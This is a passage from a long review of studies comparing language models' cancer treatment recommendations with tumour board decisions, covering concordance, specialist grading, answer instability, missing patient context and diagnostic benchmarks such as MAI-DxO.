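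A parallel study in Hyderabad, India, covered 106 patients with cancers at 21 sites. According to *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?*, in the European Society for Medical Oncology's ESMO Daily Reporter, ChatGPT fully agreed with the board on the main question in 54.7% of cases, partly in 33% and not at all in 12.3%. The researchers used GPT-4 or GPT-5, so the results combine two generations of model. Agreement was highest on whether to aim for cure or palliation, at 84.6%, and lower on the choice of drugs and tests. Counting only full matches would class all 35 partial matches as failures of the model, although the assessors preferred its plan in 21 of them and the board's in 14.

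*Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* (Zoller, Kalz and colleagues, 2026) describes HemaGuide, an agent (a program in which a language model uses other tools) for blood cancers. HemaGuide sorts each case and then consults guideline flowcharts, tools for interpreting genetic changes, or a memory of more than 2,000 past board discussions. For 15 cases, two haematologists gave its recommendations a score out of ten for similarity to the board's, and the researchers counted 8 or more as a match. The full agent matched the board in 13 cases, and the language model alone matched it in none.

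HemaGuide then matched the board in 81.8% of 555 cases from a second academic hospital. *LLM Agent Shows Concordance With Tumor Board Decisions in Hematologic Malignancies* (2026), an article in ASCO AI in Oncology, also reports a one-month silent trial, in which the system runs on current patients without influencing their care. The agent agreed with the board in 82.8% of 64 consecutive, unselected cases, which is better evidence than agreement on hand-picked old cases. But a system that looks up what boards did with similar patients should be good at predicting their decisions, including those that reflect any bad habits boards share.

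| Study | Patients | Model | Agreement with the board | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jo and colleagues | 107, pancreas and bile ducts | Four models, first answer | 49–73% | 0.12–0.43 |
| Palzer and colleagues | 50, bile ducts | GPT-5.4; Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80%; 56% | 0.69; 0.43 |
| Palzer and colleagues | 50, hepatocellular carcinoma | GPT-5.4; Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66%; 38% | 0.60; 0.31 |
| Farzaliyeva and colleagues | 300, bowel | Gemini 2.5 with guidelines | 85% | 0.79 |
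| Liu and colleagues | 125, pancreas | ChatGPT-5.2 | 95% | Not reported |
| Mergen and colleagues | 42, pancreas | Llama 3.3, best prompts | 79% | About 0.6, calculated from their figures |
| Dogan and colleagues | 100, mixed | GPT-4o | 84% | 0.76 |
| ESMO Daily Reporter | 106, mixed | GPT-4 or GPT-5 | 55% full, 33% partial | Not reported |
| Zoller and colleagues | 555, blood | HemaGuide | 82% | Not reported |

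The studies in the table can't be ranked against each other, because the meaning of a match differs in almost every one. Their results also appear well after the models are released. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and Krollmann and colleagues' results with it appeared in November.

### Asking the same question again

A language model generates text by sampling from probable continuations, so it can produce different plans from the same summary. Jo and colleagues submitted every case four times, each time in a new chat. On average, the later answers named a different category of treatment from the first, such as chemotherapy instead of surgery, in 13% of cases for Gemini 3 Pro, 23% for GPT-5.2, 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 30% for GPT-4o.

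This instability affects the concordance rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the board in 49% of cases on its first answer. When Jo and colleagues used its most frequent answer instead, and excluded nine cases that had none, agreement rose to 66%. GPT-4o ranked first on first answers, and Gemini 3 Pro on most frequent answers. The first-answer rate is closer to ordinary use, because a doctor who asks once gets something like the first answer. The rate based on the most frequent answer better reflects what the model tends to recommend.

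Earlier studies reported very different levels of consistency between repeated answers. Liao and colleagues found that only 39% of GPT-4's answers were similar across three attempts, while a head and neck cancer study in the Konzmann review reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave identical recommendations every time. Krollmann and colleagues used GPT-5.4 Thinking to compare each case with three sets of guidelines, and all three runs agreed in 61 of the 90 combinations of case and guidelines.

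Asking the model the same question several times can show a doctor that a case is uncertain, but a consistent answer may still be wrong. The rule that always recommends chemotherapy, for example, is perfectly consistent. Majority voting removes random errors, but not errors that the model makes nearly every time. One of Mergen and colleagues' two best prompts used a majority vote over seven attempts and still missed every neoadjuvant patient.

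A model's agreement with the board can improve without its advice becoming safer. Farzaliyeva and colleagues varied MedGemma's temperature, which controls how random its answers are. At the higher temperature, full agreement with the board rose from 57% to 62%, but the number of recommendations that the assessors rated as harmful also rose, from 37 to 44. The overall difference in safety was within the range of chance.

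### Does agreement fall as cases get harder?

Konzmann and colleagues describe a "complexity gradient", in which models agree with tumour boards on common cancers with clear guidelines and disagree on rare or complicated ones. In the results they report, agreement was highest for breast and prostate cancer, at up to 94% and 93%. It was 72% in a study of cancer of the larynx, and between 20% and 60% for complex cases of sarcoma, a rare group of cancers of bone and soft tissue.

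The comparison is weak because the studies also differed in their models, prompts and definitions of a match. Results vary more within breast cancer than between breast cancer and most of the supposedly harder diseases. Konzmann and colleagues acknowledge this and call for studies that vary only the difficulty of the cases.

Studies of pancreatic cancer show how unreliable such comparisons are. With Mergen and colleagues' best prompts, the model identified none of the seven patients for whom the board wanted neoadjuvant treatment. Yet ChatGPT-5.2 matched the board in all 38 of Liu and colleagues' borderline cases, in which a surgeon might be able to remove the tumour but probably not completely, and in 32 of the 36 cases in which the tumour was clearly removable. The newer model may explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues also used structured summaries and only five treatment categories,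 and they warn that the stage of the disease largely determines the answer when the categories are so broad. None of their patients had a performance status worse than 1.

Comparisons within a single study are more informative, because the model and the method stay the same. In Jo and colleagues' study, all four models disagreed with the board in 17 cases. None of these was among the 31 patients whose tumours could not be removed. Such patients are very ill, but the choice between broad categories of treatment is easy once surgery is ruled out. All four models disagreed with the board more often in pancreatic cancer, in patients whose cancer had returned or who were already on treatment, and in cases where the board had little confidence in its decision. The last result comes from only seven patients, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

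The bowel cancer results also do not change steadily with stage. Farzaliyeva and colleagues' percentages imply that Gemini disagreed with the board on 1 of 32 patients at stage I, 12 of 99 at stage II, 9 of 117 at stage III and 10 of 52 at stage IV. MedGemma disagreed on a third of the stage II patients but 7% of those at stage III. In Krollmann and colleagues' small sample, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed the guidelines in all 10 stage I cases, 5 of 10 at stage II, 6 of 8 at stage III and neither of the 2 at stage IV.

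All three models did worse at stage II than at stage III, where the disease is more advanced. This is probably because chemotherapy after surgery is standard for stage III bowel cancer, while the guidelines often allow either chemotherapy or monitoring at stage II. In Krollmann and colleagues' study, the most common serious disagreement was also over optional treatment, with the model recommending additional treatment that the guidelines didn't require.

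The model and the board therefore seem to agree less often in cases where more than one plan is defensible, which are only partly the same cases as those with sicker patients or rarer cancers. Boards probably disagree with one another over such cases too, as pancreatic cancer boards did in multicentre studies that Jo and colleagues cite, so part of the drop in agreement may not be due to errors by the model.

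### Reading a mismatch, and a match

The model often had less information than the board. Jo and colleagues list neither performance status nor comorbidity among the information in their summaries. They recorded whether a relative had come to the meeting and could support the patient, but used this only in their own analysis. Krollmann and colleagues had comorbidities on record for only 9 of their 30 patients. Neither template had a place for the constructed patient's dependent wife. When a board departs from the obvious treatment because of facts like these, the model's plan doesn't match because the model lacked that context.

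Mismatches can also arise when the model and the board differ on how much uncertainty is acceptable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended more tests in 22 of Palzer and colleagues' 50 bile duct cases, and the board did in 3. These recommendations made up 19 of the model's 22 mismatches. Pathologists had not confirmed the diagnosis in 19 of the 50 patients, so some of the extra tests may have been reasonable. Others would have delayed treatment for no benefit, and the count of matches does not separate these from the reasonable ones.

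The model's written explanations are little help in deciding whether its plan or the tumour board's was right. Jo and colleagues found them fluent and clinical in tone whether or not the recommendation was correct. They advise clinicians to check each stated fact against the original reports instead of judging how convincing the explanation sounds.

Matches between the model's plan and the board's also need scrutiny, because the model can make the same mistake as the board, and a broad category such as "chemotherapy" can hide the wrong drug or dose. Safety ratings do not fully solve this problem when the assessors belong to the board that made the original decision, as in Farzaliyeva and colleagues' study. Those assessors rated 84% of Gemini's recommendations as safe and 82% as fully concordant, and the two judgements were probably not independent.

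Patients' outcomes would be a better guide, but few researchers have followed them up. Palzer and colleagues followed four people with bile duct cancer whose board recommended surgery when GPT-5.4 did not. Surgeons removed the tumour completely in two of them, giving them a chance of cure that they might have missed under the model's advice. Both were still alive when the researchers wrote their paper. In the other two, the surgeons opened the abdomen and found that they could not remove the cancer, so the operation could not help them. One of these patients had serious complications, and both have since died.

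## Studies in which specialists grade the plans

Some researchers ask specialists to score each plan for quality, usually from 1 to 5. If the specialists also score the board's plan, the model's plan can score higher, whereas a concordance study counts every improvement on the board's plan as a mismatch. Graders can also distinguish a harmful plan from one that is merely unusual. But the scores depend on the graders, who may share the habits of one specialty or hospital and may be swayed by good writing. Graders also usually know only what the documents contain, so, like the model, they would not know about the constructed patient's wife.

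### One hundred lung cancer cases in Split

Viculin, Vrdoljak and colleagues (2026) reported the most favourable result for the models in *Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making*. They took 100 consecutive cases from the lung cancer board at the University Hospital of Split, Croatia, and gave each case to two reasoning models, OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking and one from DeepSeek.

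Most earlier studies had used tidied summaries. In Split, the models received the documents that doctors had prepared for the meeting, with the patient's name, exact age and the board's conclusion removed. These contained free-text histories, complete scan and pathology reports, and laboratory values in varying formats, sometimes out of chronological order. In 38 cases, doctors were still working out the cancer's stage. The models were prompted to act as a qualified oncologist, cite guidelines, and recommend further scans, further pathology tests and treatment. Each model answered once per case, for less than one US cent.

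The board's members decided half of the cases before they knew about the study, and the other half knowing that researchers would compare their decisions with a model's. Two lung oncologists from hospitals in other cities then graded the board's decision and both models' answers, with no labels to show the source of each. When their grades differed, they discussed the case and agreed on a grade.

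GPT-5-Thinking averaged 4.90 out of 5 in the first half and 4.79 in the second, while the board averaged 4.14 and 4.34. The DeepSeek model averaged 4.56 and 4.54. Its lead over the board in the second half could have been due to chance, as could the rise in the board's average after its members learned of the comparison.

### How large the model's lead was

These averages are not directly comparable, because the graders gave the board one overall grade for each case, while the models' figures are averages of three grades, for scans, pathology tests and treatment. GPT-5-Thinking scored at least 4.88 for both scans and pathology tests, which raised its average. In the second half, its treatment advice alone scored 4.46.

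The graders also gave each model's answer an overall grade for usefulness, which is the closest equivalent to the board's grade. GPT-5-Thinking scored 4.82 in the first half and 4.50 in the second. By this grade, its lead over the board is still 0.68 points in the first half, but in the second it is 0.16 instead of 0.45, and the confidence intervals overlap. The DeepSeek model scored 4.18 and 4.16, about level with the board in the first half and slightly below it in the second. Because the graders had to give the board a different kind of grade from the models, they presumably knew which text was the board's, which casts doubt on the blinding.

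The two graders barely agreed about the board. Before they discussed their grades, the intraclass correlation (a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.17. They gave the same grade in 31% of cases and differed by more than one point in another 31%. One grader's average was 4.26 and the other's was 3.30, although the confidence interval printed for the 3.30 doesn't match it, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint. The board's final grades average 4.24 over all 100 cases, so the discussions apparently ended close to the more generous grader's view, which helped the board. The disagreement makes the size of the model's lead uncertain, but it isn't evidence that the grading favoured the model.

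The correlation between graders was just as low for GPT-5-Thinking's answers, at no more than 0.19. This matters less because nearly all of the grades were 4 or 5, at the top of the scale, and correlation tends to be low when grades vary so little. The graders were within one point of each other on more than 90% of these answers. However, grades this close together cannot be used to distinguish a good plan from an excellent one.

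The patients were also unusually fit, as far as the records show. The documents gave a performance status for only 43 of the 100, all at grade 0 (37 patients) or grade 1 (6 patients). The Split result is therefore weak evidence about frail patients, for whom the standard treatment for the tumour is most likely to be wrong.

### Thorough answers and good plans

Viculin and colleagues suggest that models may get higher grades because they write "full checklist" answers. GPT-5-Thinking's answers were about 1,400 tokens (words or parts of words) long and organized under set headings. A board writes its recommendation for colleagues who already know the case, so it can leave out much that a grader would like to see.

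Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in a Florida study titled *An agentic generative large language model for treatment planning of colorectal cancer*, built a specialised model called GatorOnco. Five oncologists graded plans for 79 patients on five separate qualities, without knowing who or what had written them. GatorOnco's plans scored higher than the oncologists' own on readability (4.46 against 4.19) and completeness (3.91 against 3.52). The two sets of plans did not differ significantly in how well they followed current guidelines, in correctness (4.09 against 4.11) or in safety (4.22 for both). GatorOnco also had the higher combined score across all five qualities.

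The Florida oncologists also graded Llama 3.1, a small general-purpose model. Its plans scored slightly higher than the oncologists' plans for readability (4.22) and completeness (3.77) but only 2.72 for safety, which suggests that a dangerous plan can be as clear and thorough as a specialist's. The graders agreed most about completeness and least about correctness. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, found a similar weakness in general medicine, where physicians agreed least on whether an answer had applied the evidence properly to the patient.

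Longer answers tend to score higher. Zhao and colleagues told two models to answer the same questions briefly, normally or in detail, then marked the answers against criteria written by physicians. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score rose by about 0.06 for every extra 1,000 characters. Some of the increase is deserved, because a longer answer can include more correct advice. In *MedArena* (2026), a comparison of models based on clinicians' preferences, the preferred answers were also longer. After adjustment for other features, bold text and lists predicted clinicians' preferences, but length no longer did.

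*AI-Generated Treatment Recommendations in Newly Diagnosed Lung Cancer* (Popescu, Jidveian-Popescu and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model plans written in the same format for 27 patients in Bucharest. Four models filled in seven fields, including the aim of treatment, the preferred drugs and any missing information that could change the decision, in no more than 120 words. A senior oncologist entered the treatment each patient had received into the same seven fields. The human plans had an average grade of 4.52 and the four models averaged between 4.37 and 4.48, a difference that could be due to chance. Length was unrelated to the grade. Nine of the 27 patients had a performance status of 2, so this group was less fit than the one in Split.

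The Bucharest result fits the idea that format explains part of the lead in Split, but the study was too small to prove it, because with 27 patients it could have detected only a large difference. The human plan was the treatment given, not a board's recommendation, and the senior oncologist supplied three of its seven fields after the models had answered, because the notes did not contain them. The main grader was the spouse of one of the researchers, although an independent second grader found no difference either. Both graders marked only one plan as potentially unsafe, a treatment chosen by a human.

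In Adana, Turkey, graders preferred the board's plans to ChatGPT-5's. *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)* (Asoglu, Kose and colleagues, 2026) used 242 gynaecological cancer cases, with summaries that included performance status, comorbidities and the patient's preferences. Two oncologists graded the plans without knowing their source, and gave one of the two lowest grades to 1.4% of the board's plans and 5.0% of ChatGPT-5's. They agreed with each other far more closely than the graders in Split, with a kappa of 0.76 for the board's plans and 0.81 for the model's. But both worked at the board's university and may have shared its habits, while the graders in Split were outsiders.

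| Study | Patients | Human plan | Average grade, human plan | Average grade, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viculin and colleagues, first half | 50 | Board's decision | 4.14 | 4.82 (usefulness, GPT-5-Thinking) |
| Viculin and colleagues, second half | 50 | Board's decision | 4.34 | 4.50 (usefulness, GPT-5-Thinking) |
| Asoglu and colleagues | 242 | Board's decision | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Popescu and colleagues | 27 | Treatment given | 4.52 | 4.37–4.48 |
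| Lyu and colleagues | 79 | Oncologists' plans | 4.11 (correctness) | 4.09 (correctness, GatorOnco) |

In every row except the first half of the Split study, the model's average is within about 0.2 points of the human average. Specialists reading the same documents therefore see little difference in quality on average. But the worst plans are the ones that harm patients, and an average near the top of the scale can hide them.

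### The answers that scored badly

Viculin and colleagues re-examined every answer that scored 2 or less for treatment or usefulness. GPT-5-Thinking had none in the first half and three in the second, while the DeepSeek model had nine and seven. They did not examine the board's worst decisions in the same way, so it is unclear whether the board made serious errors more or less often than the models.

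In several of these cases, the models recommended stronger treatment before anyone had confirmed the stage. If a scan suggested cancer in the lymph nodes but no test had proved it, they tended to propose chemotherapy with radiotherapy, or chemotherapy and immunotherapy before and after surgery, without first advising a needle sample of the nodes. If the nodes turned out to be clear, the patient would have had treatment meant for a more advanced cancer.

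Other answers did not address a danger in the patient's history. One recommended nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, for a patient with an aortic aneurysm (a bulge in the body's main artery) and a clot in another large vessel, but did not discuss the risk. Another recommended a similar drug around the time of surgery without mentioning that the patient was taking blood thinners for an irregular heartbeat. Either treatment might have been defensible if the model had weighed the risk. In another case, the model proposed a treatment for slow-growing tumours although the pathology showed a fast-growing one.

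The aneurysm and the fast-growing tumour are examples of unused context. The unconfirmed lymph nodes are closer to missing context, but the gap was visible in the documents. Graders could therefore catch both kinds of error by reading the file.

Even with the full file, graders may overlook what a plan leaves out, especially if the plan is fluent. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) addresses this by having specialists rate 4,249 individual management options for cases that family doctors and other generalists had referred to specialists. Researchers can then mark a model down for omitting a necessary step as well as for proposing a harmful one. Following a model's advice directly could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

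### Separate scores for each part of a plan

A plan includes several decisions, and a single grade can't show which of them went wrong. Dehdab, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Precision oncology meets Generative AI*, scored five parts separately for 99 patients in Tübingen, Germany, with gastrointestinal stromal tumours, which are rare tumours of the digestive tract. They tested ChatGPT-5 and Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores were:

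| Part of the plan | ChatGPT-5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Further tests | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Type of treatment | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Order and timing | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Choice of drug | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Clinical context | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Both models did worst at recommending further tests. Dehdab and colleagues think the models had trouble working out from the referral letters what doctors had already done, and therefore what the patient still needed. The models also sometimes proposed a type of scan that was not in the guidelines they had been told to follow. Drug choice is easier in this disease, because it depends largely on the tumour's mutation and on which drugs the patient has already had.

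In Split, by contrast, advice on tests scored higher than advice on treatment, probably because the graders used a different method. In Tübingen, they compared the model's list of tests with the board's, so an unnecessary scan lowered the score. The Split graders judged whether the suggested tests were reasonable, and the tests on a thorough list usually are reasonable.

The high score for clinical context counts against the claim that models ignore the patient, but the test was easy. The prompt told the models to extract comorbidities, reasons to avoid a drug and how well the patient had tolerated treatment before making a recommendation. Cases that lacked key information were not eligible. The score therefore shows that the models could use written medical facts when reminded to look for them, but not whether they would have noticed a missing fact.

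The two graders in Tübingen agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.98). They had the board's decision as an answer key, which makes agreement easier but again assumes that the board was right. *Evaluating reasoning models for therapy recommendations in gastrointestinal stromal tumors* (Harbrücker, Menge and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful compromise. Five graders, told to ignore the wording, compared each recommendation with the board's. Two surgeons then re-examined the low-scoring recommendations and rated whether the model had understood the case and whether its plan fitted German guidelines. A plan that passes both checks but differs from the board's may be a legitimate alternative.

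According to *Head-to-Head Benchmarking of Three LLMs in Endometrial Cancer Decision-Making* (2026), an article in ASCO AI in Oncology, researchers in Rome invented 35 patients who had already had surgery for cancer of the womb lining, and deliberately left out information in some cases. GPT-5.3 Instant, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to name the stage, the risk group and the next treatment. None of these was its company's strongest model. The researchers used guidelines as the answer key. Gemini got everything right in 66% of cases, Claude in 9% and GPT in 3%. GPT typically chose the correct treatment but made an error in the staging. Two experts found major safety problems, such as overtreatment or undertreatment, in 23% of Gemini's answers, 49% of GPT's and 54% of Claude's.

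In six of the 35 cases, the researchers had removed a decisive fact. Gemini's responses included requests for more information in five of these cases, and the other two models' responses did in three each. A model can therefore both misapply the facts it has and fail to identify that another is needed.

Some of the errors occurred because the models lacked the latest guidelines. The researchers retested the models on 12 cases that none had got fully right, this time with the complete guidelines in the prompt. The number of answers with major safety problems fell from 8 to 0 for Gemini and from 10 to 4 for Claude, but stayed at 5 for GPT. A little of the improvement may be due to chance, since results usually improve when questions chosen for their poor answers are asked again.

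### Criteria written for each patient

The most detailed grading so far is in Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*. They used the records of 405 patients in China with nasopharyngeal cancer, which starts behind the nose. For each patient, they picked up to six decision points, from the first tests to follow-up after treatment, and gave the models only the information available at each one.

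Three radiation oncologists designed templates for what a good answer should contain at each stage of care. The researchers used a model to help fill in the templates with each patient's facts, and the specialists reviewed the results. This produced 17,688 criteria, each testing one thing, such as whether the answer recommends a particular investigation. An answer gains a full mark for meeting a criterion and, for some criteria, half a mark for partly meeting it. It gains nothing for an omission and loses half a mark for an error. The researchers then convert the marks to a scale from 0 to 100.

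A language model did most of the marking. In a sample, it agreed with three clinicians on 80% of criteria, while the clinicians agreed with one another on 84%. Agreement was lowest on whether the answer had correctly judged the patient's current condition and whether the evidence was sufficient for a decision.

The 30 models tested did much worse at staging than at diagnosis or treatment. Their scores for decision quality ranged from 9 to 56 in staging, compared with 57 to 95 in diagnosis and 32 to 94 in treatment. Models misread how far the tumour had grown, counted doubtful lymph nodes as cancerous or applied the staging rules wrongly. The staging score is harsh because one mistake about the tumour can also make the overall stage wrong. Clinicians did not take the same test, so it is unclear how far below a specialist the models were. A wrong stage can lead to the wrong treatment, much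 as unconfirmed lymph nodes did in Split.

In treatment planning, the models made more omissions than errors. All 30 together made an error on 3% of the criteria for treatment decisions and left out something required on 19%. The omissions included chemotherapy alongside radiotherapy and adjustments for how well the patient was tolerating treatment. A plan with such a gap can still look reasonable to someone grading it as a whole.

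More detailed instructions reduced the omissions but caused other problems. The quality of decisions fell in all 30 models when Zhang and colleagues asked only for the patient's current status and the next step, and rose in 28 when they listed what the answer should cover. With the list, however, 28 models also made more claims that the record did not support, and 19 did worse on the safety criteria. One answer recommended interrupting radiotherapy without establishing that the patient was still receiving it.

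### Whether newer models do better

Newer models have closed some of these gaps. In the nasopharyngeal study, GPT-5.1 scored 94 for treatment and omitted required treatment decisions on only 0.8% of criteria, compared with 19% for HealthGPT-Pro, a small medical model. However, it still made errors on 29% of the criteria for the staging decision, and Gemini 3.1, the best model at staging, made errors on 28%. GPT-5.6 Luna scored slightly lower overall than GPT-5.1, although it is from a later generation.

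The gynaecological results from Adana are less encouraging. ChatGPT-5 received its lowest grades for patients who needed newly introduced drugs or genetic testing and for those with rare tumours, for whom it gave generic plans that ignored the exact tumour type. It also did worse when treatment might have to preserve fertility, which depends on the patient's wishes as well as the tumour. When Asoglu and colleagues asked about each case three times on the same day, the core recommendation stayed the same in only 37% of cases. They also point out that the older GPT-4o had agreed with another hospital's board about as often as ChatGPT-5 agreed with theirs, although the patients were different.

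## Tests of what models do with patient context

Researchers can test directly for missing and unused context by withholding a fact from the model or adding one to an otherwise identical case. The largest experiments that withhold facts concern diagnosis, so they apply only partly to treatment planning.

### Cases revealed in stages

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 teaching cases. In each case, the model first listed the diseases that could explain the symptoms (the differential diagnosis), then chose tests, named the final diagnosis and planned the patient's management. It received more information as the case went on, even after a wrong answer.

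Models did best at the final diagnosis and worst at the differential. According to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, all of them failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time. The paper itself reports failure rates "often exceeding" 80%. Its scoring accounts for much of that figure, because an answer passed only if it included every correct disease and no incorrect one. A list with four of the five correct diseases therefore failed. On average accuracy, which evidently gives partial credit, the models scored between 81% and 90% across all types of question, but the differential was still about 21 percentage points below the final diagnosis.

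Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early. Their failure rate can't show this, because it counts lists that are too long as well as lists that are too short. They left reasoning off in every model that had a setting for it, and they did not test clinicians on the same cases.

A study of real emergency patients in Boston suggests the opposite. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes how researchers tested an OpenAI reasoning model at three moments between the patient's arrival and admission. Reviewers graded the diagnoses without knowing whether the model or a physician had made them. The model's lead was largest on arrival, when the least information was available. At that stage, its list included a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of 76 cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians'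 lists, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

The two results are compatible, because a list can contain the right disease and omit others that a careful doctor would want to rule out. In the constructed patient's case, a model could attribute the breathlessness to the lung disease he does have and never mention heart failure. Neither study let the model request more information, so they measure how well it reasons with incomplete information, not whether it detects that something is missing.

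### When the model chooses the questions

Microsoft's MAI-DxO does have to collect its own facts. In this system, one language model plays a panel of doctors who decide together what to ask next. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts with two or three sentences about the patient. It can then ask about the history or the examination, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case and releases a finding only in reply to a specific request.

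*Science* published the current MAI-DxO results in October 2026, and Microsoft AI announced them in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the very hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and the internet. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The Korean article *Better Than Doctors* (Park, 2026) reports that physicians without reference material got 22% of the hard cases right. The physicians were generalists, though, and a hospital would normally pass such cases to specialists or a team.

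In one case from the 2025 version, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working alone, suspected that antibiotics had poisoned the patient, ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, and got the diagnosis wrong at an estimated cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO, running on o3, asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795. Both used the same model, so the difference came from how Microsoft had organised the model's work. Over all the cases, MAI-DxO raised o3's accuracy only from 78.6% to 81.9%, but it cut the average cost from $7,850 to $4,735.

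The test has limited implications for treatment planning, partly because the system received examination findings as text in clinical language and never had to obtain or interpret a physical sign. Some of the findings were also invented. At first the gatekeeper answered "not available" when the published case lacked a detail, but this let the player infer that the question was unproductive. Nori and colleagues therefore had the gatekeeper make up realistic findings that fitted the rest of the case. Physicians who checked 508 of its replies, both real and invented, flagged eight as potentially problematic and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

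The gatekeeper's invented replies keep the test fair, but they remove a common difficulty of hospital work, where some questions have no known answer. If MAI-DxO asked who lives with the constructed patient, the gatekeeper would make up a plausible answer.

The study also measured diagnosis, not the choice of treatment. Having a dependant at home has no bearing on which disease the patient has, so asking about one does not help the system diagnose him. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a practical system would have to consider the patient's discomfort, waiting times and which tests are available locally. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish outcomes for patients.

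The researchers told the models to ask questions, but a doctor who pastes in a case summary and requests a plan usually gives no such instruction. The Rome study of womb cancer is closer to that situation. Each model in that study requested more information in only some of the cases with a fact removed, so a doctor can't yet rely on a model to ask. Asking more isn't always better either, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's many requests for extra tests in bile duct cancer showed.

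### Adding what the patient wants

A researcher can test whether a model ignores context by changing a single sentence. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) used two cases derived from American care notes, one about a patient on chemotherapy and one about a patient with chest discomfort. Basu added a statement of what the patient wanted, such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life, and stated the opposite in another version. Other pairs of statements covered risk, the burden of treatment, cost, autonomy, and natural or conventional treatment. A control version contained no preference. GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 answered every version once and rated their own recommendations from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive).

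All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings changed by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13% to 27% of the four-point maximum. (The paper also gives a range of 3% to 7%, apparently because it divides by four twice.) Statements about risk and quality of life changed the ratings most, and statements about autonomy least. When the patient's preference implied gentler or stronger treatment, DeepSeek-R1's ratings always changed in the expected direction, compared with 75% of the time for GPT-5.2 and Claude and 62.5% for Gemini.

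Basu interprets the results to mean that a model can reassure the reader that it has considered the patient's wishes while giving much the same advice. This is a real danger for a doctor who reads the explanation to check whether the plan fits. However, the experiment is weak evidence of how large the danger is, because the models produced the ratings themselves, no clinician checked them, and there were only two cases. Claude and Gemini also gave an average rating of 2 when no preference was stated, so a request for gentler treatment could lower their rating by one point at most. A small change may also be correct, since someone who values quality of life over length of life may still need prompt tests for chest pain.

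In these two cases, the hospital's choice of model would have affected the advice more than the patient's wishes did. With no preference stated, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, which was 1.5 points above Claude and Gemini. The patient's stated preferences shifted no model's score by more than 1.1 points on average.

Basu then tried six kinds of prompt on GPT-5.2 with the heart case. The model's average shift rose from 17% to 23% of the maximum when it was told to score each option against several criteria, and fell slightly when it was told to list the patient's values before reasoning. None of the differences was statistically significant.

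When an experiment adds a fact about a patient, clinicians need to decide beforehand whether and how the plan should change, because a changed plan isn't always a better one. Basu cites an experiment by Omar and colleagues in which labels for race, housing or sexual orientation altered recommendations across 1.7 million model outputs. A patient without a home may need a different plan, because some treatments require somewhere to recover or store medicines, but sexual orientation would rarely justify a change.

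### Revising a judgement

The script concordance test, which medical educators have used for decades, meets this requirement. Test-takers read a short case and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then learn one new fact and judge how far it should change their opinion of that diagnosis or treatment. For the constructed patient, the proposal might be chemotherapy with radiotherapy, and the new fact might be that his ankles swell in the evening. A panel of experienced doctors answers the same question, and the score depends on how well an answer matches the panel's.

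McCoy and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 750 such questions, according to PCMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, while GPT-4o scored 63.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1%. On several of the tests, models did at least as well as medical students, but not as well as senior trainees or qualified specialists. The models typically reacted too strongly, choosing extreme answers too often and changing their judgement in response to facts that should have made no difference.

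*PCMED Project* suggests that training models to reason step by step might make them less flexible under uncertainty, but this pattern doesn't hold for every reasoning model. In an earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, GPT-4o beat the reasoning model o1-preview by 63.6% to 58.5%. In the later version, the top scorer was o3, which is also a reasoning model. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

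The same model can overreact to a clinical finding and underreact to a patient's wish. Guidelines link treatments to findings far more often than to wishes, and models have probably learned the same emphasis. The tests differ too much to confirm this or rule it out.

### Liver function and performance status

In the South Korean study *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined which facts mattered most in practice. They used a national registry of 13,614 patients with this liver cancer and gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 details of each patient's tumour, liver function and performance status. The models chose the treatment the patient had received in only 27% to 33% of cases.

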